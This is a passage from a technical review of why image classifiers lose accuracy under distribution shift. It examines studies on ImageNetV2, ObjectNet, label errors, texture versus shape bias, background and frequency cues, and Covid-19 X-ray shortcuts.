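To measure the effect in the real data, they showed photographs from both sets to 40 new workers each. The mean selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would have been if its photographs had been as recognisable as the originals. Reweighting by the new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 votes are still noisy, so some of the same bias remains. A standard statistical correction for it reduced the estimated drop to 4.6 points, and a model of the true frequencies gave their main estimate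 of 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

On that estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from less recognisable photographs. Engstrom and colleagues think the remaining 3.6 may still be too large, since their model treats all workers as equally strict. The original photographs also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones passed only one.

The remaining 3.6 points are well under half of the drop. That would refute the strong reading for ImageNetV2 if the other 8.1 points had nothing to do with shortcuts, but shortcuts may contribute to them. When an object is small or half hidden, a network has less information about it and may depend more on the background. Selection frequency measures how many people recognise the class in a photograph, but doesn't identify what makes the photograph hard. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters and unusual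 poses, but tested none of these.

### People on the same photographs

If the new photographs are simply harder, people should also do worse on them. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five of its own authors, who first trained on the 1,000 classes. Each then labelled 1,000 photographs from the original set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Three had reviewed these photographs for an earlier stage of the project but had not looked at them for six months. The other two (D and E in the table) had never seen them.

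Shankar and colleagues measured multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any valid label for the photograph. A picture of a desk usually also shows a screen and a keyboard, but ordinary scoring accepts only one of the three labels. The table compares the five people with three convolutional networks: a ResNet-50, a larger network trained partly on deliberately altered images (AdvProp), and one trained on a billion Instagram images (FixRes).

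| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 points |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 points |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 points |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 points |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 points |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 points |

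The networks lost accuracy, but the people lost almost none. With 1,000 photographs per set, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way for the ResNet-50's drop and about 2 for each person's, so the people's accuracy may have dropped slightly. The difference remained on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which exclude the dog breeds that caused many of the human errors and could have hidden a drop elsewhere. On these classes, four of the five people changed by less than a point and the fifth lost 1.8, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

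This seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues, whose workers found the new photographs less recognisable, but the tasks were different. An online worker scanning 48 photographs for desks may miss a desk in the corner of one. Shankar's labelers spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph, could take much longer over a hard one, and also got credit for naming the screen instead of the desk. Both results can hold if the new photographs must be examined more carefully but still contain enough information for a correct answer.

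The two corrections therefore measure different things. Engstrom and colleagues estimate the drop on photographs that are equally easy to recognise, and Shankar and colleagues show how much networks lose where careful people lose almost nothing. Subtracting both corrections from the drop would probably count some percentage points twice, because a cluttered photograph is likely to have several valid labels and to get fewer votes for any one of them.

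### ObjectNet and its clutter

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to break the usual links between an object's class and its background, rotation and viewpoint. They paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose the kind of room (from four), the object's rotation (from 50) and the camera viewpoint (from three), so a kettle was about as likely to appear in a bedroom as in a kitchen. Some cues remained because certain classes tend to have particular colours, people hold some objects more often than others, and some objects are hard to pose as instructed.

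The final set has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, of which 113 match ImageNet classes. On those 113, six networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on the same classes in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the random rooms, rotations and viewpoints. Their evidence is that a ResNet-152's accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst room, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints.

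These gaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms separately for each class and then averaged the best and the worst over all classes. Each class has roughly 160 photographs, or 40 per room. Even if the network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, the same as its overall accuracy, the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points on average by chance. Real accuracy varies between classes, which makes the chance gap somewhat smaller, but most of the reported gap could still be noise. A better analysis would use half of the photographs to identify each class's best and worst rooms and measure the gap on the other half.

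ObjectNet photographs also tend to show several objects, while most ImageNet photographs show one. If the label is "kettle", a network gets no credit for naming the table under it. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for the full photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from about 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports a solid improvement from the same boxes with different networks.

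Borji's own code gave a larger gain of 20 to 30 points, but it started from a lower accuracy on the full photographs, possibly because he left out a step that averages predictions over altered copies of each image. The smaller gain of 10 to 15 points comes from comparing the results of two different programs. Subtracting that smaller gain from the published drop leaves 25 to 35 points. Borji estimates that at least 15 points would remain even with a gain of 30, although subtracting 30 from the published drop gives 10 to 15.

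Neither figure is a proper ID-to-OOD comparison, because Borji cropped the ObjectNet photographs but not the ImageNet ones. Cropping can also raise accuracy in distribution. In another of his experiments, on ten classes from a different photo collection, a network trained and tested on object boxes scored 78%, against 66.9% for one trained and tested on full photographs. Cropping would probably help less on ImageNet, where objects already fill more of the picture, but any gain there would increase the remaining drop.

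The crops also don't separate the explanations because, as with the camera traps, cropping to a box removes the background, enlarges the object and cuts out other things the network might name. Only removing the background relates to a background shortcut. No one has measured human accuracy on the crops. Barbu and colleagues report about 95% for seven people, but they asked which objects were present in the whole scene, which is easier than giving a single correct label. Borji found wrong labels in ObjectNet, and objects that people could recognise only after careful study, but didn't count either.

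### Wrong labels

Estimates of label errors in the ImageNet validation set depend heavily on the method used to find them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first gives 6%, based on photographs that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. Experts then judged that about 16% of the unflagged photographs were also mislabeled, which brings the total close to 20%. That total includes photographs for which two labels fit equally well. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters judged only about half of the set. The other photographs kept their original label because a group of networks all agreed with it. The process left 3,163 of the 50,000 photographs with no acceptable label.

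Wrong labels distort the measured drop mainly when they are more common in one test set than in the other. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of the photographs in both sets and never matches a wrong label. If 5% of the ID labels and 10% of the OOD labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 76% in distribution and 72% out of distribution, and the 4-point drop is due entirely to the labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong in both sets, a real drop of 10 points is measured as 9.

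Classifiers probably do match wrong labels sometimes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that ImageNet's training and validation sets came from the same procedure. Shankar and colleagues describe a wedding photograph whose official label is "picket fence". A network trained on many such labels might learn which object the labelers tended to name, which would help less on a test set with other labelers.

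Scoring by all valid labels solves much of the problem. Shankar and colleagues found that it raised their networks' accuracy by a median of 8.9 points. With this scoring, the networks lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 11 to 14 points that Recht and colleagues found with ordinary scoring. Some of that difference may be because Shankar and colleagues tested newer networks.

### Test sets selected for failure

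ImageNet-A needs a different correction. Hendrycks and colleagues collected photographs and kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so a ResNet-50's accuracy on it is close to zero by design. If we took the ImageNet validation set and discarded every photograph that a network with 76% accuracy gets right, its accuracy would also drop 76 points to 0%, without any photographs from a new source.

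Other networks also lose accuracy on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, to the extent that they share its mistakes. A similar convolutional network will probably share more of them than a vision transformer will, so ImageNet-A gives a biased comparison of the two. A fair comparison also needs networks matched in other respects. ImageNet-A is still useful for finding what kinds of photographs networks fail on, but estimating a drop in accuracy would require the discarded photographs too.

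### Newer networks

The networks in the original ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet studies are old. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. To test it on ImageNet, its developers kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output. DINOv3 was more accurate than its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 and PE, which learned from images paired with text, do about as well as DINOv3 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. PE is slightly ahead of DINOv3 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and DINOv3 is the best of the three on ImageNet-C.

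These are gains in OOD accuracy, so the drop shrinks only by the amount they exceed the gains in ID accuracy. Also, if the networks' pretraining images included many drawings, ImageNet-Sketch is no longer fully out of distribution, and a high score on it is little evidence of how well a network would handle a kind of image it had never seen.

### A procedure

Someone who wants to explain a drop can first work out how much there is to explain:

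1. Check the labels. Draw a random sample from both test sets, have the same people list every valid label without knowing which set a photograph came from, and rescore the classifier on the same classes in both.
2. Check the difficulty against people. Have them classify the same photographs under the same scoring, and crop both sets or neither. If people lose accuracy too, the new photographs are probably harder in themselves.
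3. Check the selection. Find out whether a classifier's mistakes or a noisy human vote decided which photographs entered the test set. Noisy votes can be collected again and corrected for, while a set filtered by mistakes can't give the size of a drop.
4. State the remaining drop, its margin of error and the correction behind it. For ImageNetV2 this is 3.6 ± 1.5 points on equally recognisable photographs, averaged over many networks, or about 8.4 ± 3.5 points for a ResNet-50 scored on all valid labels. For ObjectNet it is roughly 25 to 35 points for the older networks, with no margin of error and no matching crop of ImageNet.

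## Testing whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue

Once an investigator suspects that a cue explains a drop in accuracy, the next step is to test whether the classifier uses that cue. Ideally, a test would change only the cue. In practice, other things change too, and most disputes about these tests concern those other changes.

### Cue conflict

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs). They first tried taking texture away. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and on drawings of an object's edges, but they had never seen such images in training, which could explain the result without any reliance on texture. The team therefore made images that keep a natural-looking surface but in which shape and texture point to different classes:

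1. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, bottle and truck.
2. They collected 48 pictures of textures, three per class. For an elephant, this was a patch of skin. For a bottle, it was a picture filled with bottles.
3. They kept only pictures that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly, so that each cue was enough by itself.
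4. They combined the two kinds of picture by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another while keeping its main contours. One of the 1,280 results is a cat with elephant skin.
5. They asked people and networks which of the 16 classes each image showed.

If $S$ is the share of answers that match the shape and $T$ the share that match the texture, then

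$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for the ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. These networks therefore usually classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people usually classify it as a cat.

The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their ResNet-50 matched the shape on 11.7% of the images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. On the other 40%, it named a third class.

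Shape bias can therefore rise without the network recognising more shapes. Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that had learned its features by predicting how far photographs had been rotated. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. But it matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%). Most of the difference in shape bias came from matching the texture less often (29.8% against 48.2%), which cannot be seen from the shape bias alone.

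### Where the texture bias comes from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks relied on surface patterns because of the training data rather than the architecture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. Training and testing both involved style transfer, so they used a different algorithm for each, which makes it less likely that the network had only adapted to one algorithm's output.

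Hermann and colleagues got a similar change without using paintings. Standard training uses random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but only a fragment of its outline, so fur is the more dependable cue. When they cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then altered the training photographs in ways that disturb fine surface detail, adding each change to the previous ones.

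| Training of the ResNet-50 | Matches shape | Matches texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Also crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Also more frequent alterations and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

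Here the network does match more shapes, but its in-distribution accuracy drops by 5.5 points. Texture bias therefore comes largely from how people train these networks. Whether a higher shape bias goes with higher accuracy out of distribution is a separate question.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They used large letters (shape) built from small copies of another letter (texture), so the two cues differed only in size. AlexNet, an early CNN, and a ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. This shows that the networks can learn shape when only shape predicts the label. In ImageNet both cues predict the label, so we can't directly infer from this experiment which one training would favour there.

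Their last experiment shows that finding a cue in a network's hidden layers is not enough to establish that the network's answers depend on it. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on the output of its last convolutional layers to identify either the shape or the texture in the conflict images. The linear classifier identified the shape correctly 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%, where guessing would give 6.25%. Yet the network's own answer matched the shape on only about one image in six.

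### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of the test with cue-conflict images. First, style transfer brings over colours and small contours along with the texture, so an answer that matches the texture picture need not be due to texture. Second, the texture covers the whole image while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, so it gets more evidence for the texture's class. Third, people answered by clicking icons that showed each class's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

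Geirhos and colleagues ran control experiments that bear on two of these points. In the first, they filled an object's silhouette with the texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was less pronounced, as one would expect if the painted background had been adding to it, although a plain silhouette also differs from a repainted photograph in other ways. In the second, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture's class. People still showed a substantial shape bias, which counts against the idea that they had misunderstood the task. It doesn't count against the possibility that the icons influenced their choices, because the icons were presumably the same as before.

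The more basic objection is that a conflict image shows which cue a network prefers, not whether it needs that cue. Suppose a network can recognise a cat equally well from its fur or its outline. Shown images of cats with elephant skin, it has to choose between outline and skin, and might always choose skin. Its shape bias would then be zero, yet it would lose no accuracy on cat photographs too blurred to show fur.

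Burgert and colleagues instead take one cue away and measure how much accuracy is left. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes and altered each in four ways:

- To remove global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid of tiles and shuffled them.
- To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
- To remove texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but keeps strong edges.
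- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to shades of grey.

Twenty people saw the images for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| Cue removed | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
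| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when texture is removed from the images, but only 28% when local shape is removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model depends mainly on local shape, and that better training substantially reduces this dependence, even with the same architecture.

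The 80% understates how much texture matters across ImageNet. Most of the 800 photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so the network could lose some information and still classify them correctly. The classes were also broad, which makes texture less important, because one can tell a dog from a truck without seeing the dog's coat. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but texture mattered about twice as much as the smaller experiment suggests. The Chesapeake Bay retriever, which a network has to distinguish from other retrievers, was among the classes that lost the most accuracy from smoothing.

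The two edits also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured the remaining texture by local contrast and fine detail, and the remaining shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. A filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied equally on texture and shape would therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle, so the gap between 80% and 28% overstates the difference in reliance by an unknown amount.

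Shuffling also adds straight seams between the tiles. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these seams by drawing them onto the intact photograph.

| Grid | Standard ResNet-50, seams only | Standard ResNet-50, shuffled | Modern ResNet-50, seams only | Modern ResNet-50, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 80.9% | 54.8% | 87.0% | 83.7% |
| 8×8 | 54.0% | 6.9% | 55.4% | 34.4% |

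On the 8×8 grid, the seams alone lowered the standard network's accuracy by 46 points, about half the drop from shuffling. Some of this is an effect of disrupting shape, since the seams also interrupt the object's contours. But a good part of the 72% that the network lost on the 6×6 grid may be due to lines that were absent from its training images.

The 8×8 results suggest that familiarity with seams isn't the main reason modern training helps. The two networks coped about equally badly with the seams alone, but the modern one kept far more accuracy when the tiles moved. The modern ResNet-50 did train on photographs with rectangular pieces pasted in or erased, which could have made it used to seams, and Burgert and colleagues mention such similarities between training and test images as a limitation.

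The scoring rule also widened the gap between networks and people. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right class a probability above 0.5, whereas people just had to choose the right class. When the network's most probable class is taken as its answer, the standard ResNet-50 scores 36% without local shape, which is a fairer figure to compare with people's 76%.

### "Texture" and "local shape"

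The two titles contradict each other in large part because the papers define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues define it as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allow small shapes inside it, which is why they used a picture filled with bottles as the texture of a bottle. Burgert and colleagues reserve the word for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the form of an object's parts as local shape. If a network classifies an image as a bottle because it detects many small bottle necks, it has used texture by the first definition and local shape by the second.

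A 6×6 grid cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, networks that can combine information only within small windows of the image. A BagNet with windows 33 pixels wide put the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a ResNet-50. It has no access to an object's overall shape, so its accuracy is evidence that local patterns predict the label well. But only about 2% of its windows fit entirely inside a tile, so shuffling the tiles disrupts nearly all of them. An experimenter who didn't know how the network worked would conclude from the shuffling that it relies on local shape, and someone who gave it conflict images might well conclude that it relies on texture.

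Together, the two experiments indicate that a standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on patterns a few dozen pixels wide, much more than people do. They don't show how much of this dependence is on surface texture and how much is on contour. Their results on global shape are largely consistent. The standard network lost 17% of its accuracy when the photograph was scrambled into nine large tiles, so it can usually recognize objects without the overall outline. People lost less than 4%, so they usually can too, even though they strongly prefer shape when the cues conflict.

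The distinction matters for explaining an accuracy drop only if the two cues change differently in the test data, as they do in drawings. The standard ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues got 76.6% on ImageNet and 22.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. That drop is hard to reconcile with a network that needs little besides the contours of parts, unless the network can't use pencil lines because they differ too much from edges in photographs.

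Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical images and on aerial photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, and the aerial ones on texture. Relying on colour or texture is not necessarily a shortcut, because either cue may remain reliable in new images. The texture of ploughed rows, for example, should identify farmland in the next county too.

### Swapping the background

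The cue is less in doubt when it is the background, because researchers can cut the object out of the image. *Noise or Signal* (2020) did this with ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes.

 

The Mixed-Same test set places each object on a background from another photograph of the same class. Mixed-Rand takes the background from a random photograph, so it gives no information about the label. *Noise or Signal* defines the background gap as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain cut-and-paste artefacts, but their effects cancel out in the subtraction if they reduce accuracy equally on both sets.

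Because the same objects appear on both kinds of background, the gap can't come from conflict images being harder for other reasons, as it can with natural photographs. If $a$ and $b$ are again the accuracies on agreeing and conflict images, and the random backgrounds come equally often from all nine classes, then one in nine agrees with the object by chance and

$$\text{background gap} = a - \left(\tfrac{1}{9}a + \tfrac{8}{9}b\right) = \tfrac{8}{9}(a-b).$$

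In an invented example, a gap of 8 points means that a conflicting background lowers accuracy by 9 points. If the background agrees in 95% of images in distribution and 50% out of distribution, as in the earlier calculation, the changed mix lowers accuracy by $0.45 \times 9$, or about 4 points. A classifier can thus have a clear background gap even when something else causes most of a 20-point drop. The calculation assumes that the effect is as large in natural photographs as in composites, and the effect could be quite different with finer classes.

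*Noise or Signal* also confirms that networks can classify from backgrounds alone. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks far outperformed people on ImageNet photographs with the object removed. These results show that networks can use information in the background, but they are weaker evidence about what a network does when the object is visible. How the object is removed also matters, because cutting out a bird along its outline leaves its shape visible.

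### Photographs that show only the cue

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, avoid editing altogether by looking for real photographs that contain the cue and not the object. Their method also finds cues that nobody had suspected. It starts from the score $f_k(x)$ that a network gives to class $k$ for image $x$, and splits it into parts:

$$f_k(x) = \alpha_1(x) + \alpha_2(x) + \dots + \alpha_D(x) + c_k.$$

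Here $c_k$ is a constant and each $\alpha$ measures one way the training photographs of the class differ. For hummingbirds, one component was high for photographs with a bird feeder. A feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

To see what a component responds to, the researchers changed a plain grey image step by step to increase the component's value. For the feeder component, the result looked like a feeder with no bird. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny deliberate alterations to images, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise. One person then looked at the ten most promising components of each class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and a second person checked the results. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. For instance, graffiti counted towards "freight car"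 and eucalyptus leaves towards "koala".

For each of 100 of these cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that show the cue but not the object, and named the collection Spurious ImageNet. They use a score called the AUC to measure how well a network separates these from test photographs of the object. For hummingbirds, the AUC is the chance that the network assigns a higher hummingbird probability to a random photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of a feeder without one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

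| Network | Training data | Mean AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 used to find the cues | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a modern CNN | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, which probably helps a network distinguish feeders from birds.

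The scores of different networks aren't strictly comparable. A photograph entered the collection only if at least two of four classifiers gave it the wrong class. The first network in the table was one of the four, and a smaller ConvNeXt was another. As with ImageNet-A, this selection biases the scores against these two and similar networks. The vision transformers weren't used in the selection, so their scores are better evidence that a cue found in one network also misleads others. But even for them, a score slightly below 1 doesn't necessarily mean reliance on the cue, because a hummingbird hidden in leaves can get a low probability just because it is hard to see.

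It is less clear that this lowers accuracy. A photograph of a feeder with no bird may have no correct answer among the 1,000 classes, but the network must still choose one. Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that such a cue doesn't necessarily hurt test performance, but it does cause an error when the photograph also shows another class on the list. They found photographs of bees on a feeder that four networks classified as hummingbirds, and photographs of fountains that networks classified as fireboats because of the jet of water.

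They also subtracted the positive contribution of the cue components from the first network's scores. The network's AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. So a network can be easy to fool with these cues even if it gets very little of its in-distribution accuracy from them.

### Filtering frequencies

Some patterns are hard to see or name in a photograph but easy to isolate mathematically. Any image is a sum of wave patterns that differ in direction and in fineness, from slow changes of brightness to thin stripes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, search for small sets of these waves, or frequencies, that are enough for a network to recognise a class:

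1. Divide the frequencies into large blocks and draw many random selections, each with 60% of the blocks.
2. Filter a sample of training photographs so that only the selected frequencies remain, and measure the network's error penalty on each class.
3. Keep the selections with the lowest penalty for each class, divide them into smaller blocks and repeat.

After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain ($0.6^6 \approx 0.047$). If the network still recognises more than a chosen share of a class's photographs from those frequencies, Wang and colleagues count the class as subject to a frequency shortcut. They found such classes in all four networks they tested, which included CNNs and vision transformers.

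The most extreme case was "window screen". A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, recognised 66% of the ordinary photographs of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies mainly on those frequencies. But the filter may instead make almost any photograph look like a mesh. The measure counts only photographs of window screens, so it would also be high if the network called every filtered image a window screen. Testing the network on filtered photographs of zebras and teapots would show which explanation is right.

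Wang and colleagues then compared classes with and without frequency shortcuts on several test sets. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C, which mostly keep the texture of the original photographs, the networks did better on the shortcut classes, as they had on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, they did about equally well on both groups. On the paintings, cartoons and toys of ImageNet-R, they did worse on the shortcut classes. Most of the frequency patterns correspond to textures, so the advantage disappears when the texture is lost.

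This comparison of classes is not an experiment on the cue. Window screens may be easier to photograph clearly than other objects, and harder to draw, whatever frequencies a network uses. But the order of the two groups reverses between test sets for the same networks, and a fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't cause that.

A comparison of two networks supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found the most shortcut learning in CCT, a compact vision transformer. CCT was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (80.6% against 80.1%) and considerably more accurate on ImageNet-C (57.7% against 48.9%). The two architectures also differ, so shortcuts may not explain CCT's advantage, but they clearly didn't prevent it from doing well.

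Relying on these patterns therefore need not lower accuracy on ImageNet-C, where they remain largely correlated with the labels. The networks use the patterns on both datasets, but the patterns are shortcuts only for ImageNet-R.

### Covid-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such networks relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease, and failed on X-rays from new hospitals. They blame the way developers assembled the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. For example, if the positive X-rays come from one source and the negative ones from another, anything that identifies the source also predicts the diagnosis.

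Editing an X-ray by hand requires knowing which details to change. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, DeGrave and colleagues used techniques for explaining a network's decisions together with generative adversarial networks, which pair a network that makes images with one trained to tell them from real ones. Once trained, the image-making network can redraw a negative X-ray to look like a positive one from the same data. If the redrawing changes the lettering in the corner as well as the lungs, the lettering is a candidate shortcut.

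*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists text annotations and the patient's position as typical shortcut cues. It describes shortcut learning as a major reason why a review found no clinically viable models a year into the pandemic. Both cues are easy to describe and have nothing to do with the disease, so testing for them avoids the arguments over what "texture" means.

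*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the X-ray collections themselves for cues by checking whether networks built to detect one particular cue can separate positive from negative X-rays.

 

*Training certified detectives* reports that image sharpness and contrast were enough to predict the label in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists put together, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Even so, a network trained on COVIDx might ignore sharpness and contrast.

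The X-ray case comes closer than the ImageNet studies to a full shortcut explanation because it combines confounders in the data, evidence that the networks used them, and a drop in accuracy at new hospitals. But new hospitals also have different machines and patients, so the drop alone doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy was due to the confounders. DeGrave and colleagues add that testing on outside data isn't enough to show that a network relies on signs of disease. If the second hospital also uses different lettering on its Covid-19 X-rays than on its other X-rays, a network that relies on the lettering will do well there too.

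## Whether reliance on shortcuts predicts accuracy under shift

Testing one network can show that it uses a cue, but not how much accuracy it loses on new images as a result. Comparing many networks comes closer to measuring that loss, because if a shortcut causes the drop in accuracy, the networks that rely on it more should lose more.

The changed-mix formula makes this prediction exact. If the cue agrees with the label in 95% of ID images and 50% of OOD images, as in the earlier example, each extra percentage point in the accuracy gap between agreeing and conflict images should add 0.45 points to the drop. A network with no gap should lose accuracy only from other causes. Plotting the drop against the gap for many networks would separate the part due to the changed mix from the part due to other causes, as long as the other causes don't also vary with the gap.

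The published comparisons are less direct. Some measure a general tendency, such as shape bias, instead of the gap for a named cue. Others infer reliance from how in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy vary together.

### Three biases in 48 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without outside data. They kept the architecture fixed because two architectures can differ in both a bias and accuracy for unrelated reasons, which would create a misleading correlation. The networks differed only in how they were trained. For example, some were trained on heavily altered photographs, and others on images altered slightly to fool the network, a method called adversarial training.

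They measured three ways in which networks differ from people:

- Shape bias, on the cue-conflict images.
- Frequency bias. They filtered photographs so that only the coarsest or only the finest wave patterns remained, then divided accuracy on the filtered photographs by accuracy on the originals.
- The critical band, which is the range of frequencies where added noise stops the network from recognising objects. In people it is about one octave wide, and in networks it is wider.

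They then measured accuracy on four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Images |
| --- | --- |
| In distribution | ImageNet validation set, with original and with corrected labels; ImageNetV2 |
| Robustness | ImageNet-C, a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-A |
| Concepts | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, photographs repainted in artistic styles |
| Adversarial | Photographs altered to fool the particular network |

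No bias predicted accuracy on all four types of test (in-distribution, robustness, concept and adversarial). Networks with a higher shape bias had clearly lower in-distribution accuracy. Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on the concept tests but no correlation with robustness. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose and then fell as shape bias increased. Networks with a narrower critical band were more accurate on the in-distribution and robustness tests but less accurate on adversarial images, with many exceptions.

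The frequency results were the most surprising. Networks that could use the finest patterns did better on everything except adversarial images, although people can barely see anything in photographs filtered to show only those patterns. The gains levelled off, and even the best of these networks recognised only 9% of photographs from fine patterns alone. Gavrikov and Keuper worry that frequency shortcuts common to the test sets might produce this correlation, but they note that it would be odd for such different test sets to all contain the same shortcuts.

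Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that generalisation is too complex for a single bias to explain. Their conclusion is weak evidence against shortcut learning, because shape bias helped the ordinary networks on sketches and repainted photographs, where natural texture is missing or scrambled.

The study also correlates each bias with accuracy rather than with the drop, which matters particularly for shape bias. In a hypothetical example, one network scores 76% on ImageNet and 40% on corrupted photographs, and a more shape-biased one scores 71% and 40%. The second network's drop is smaller, 31 points instead of 36, but only because it does worse on ImageNet. The smaller drop is of no use to a developer, so a fair comparison has to hold in-distribution accuracy fixed.

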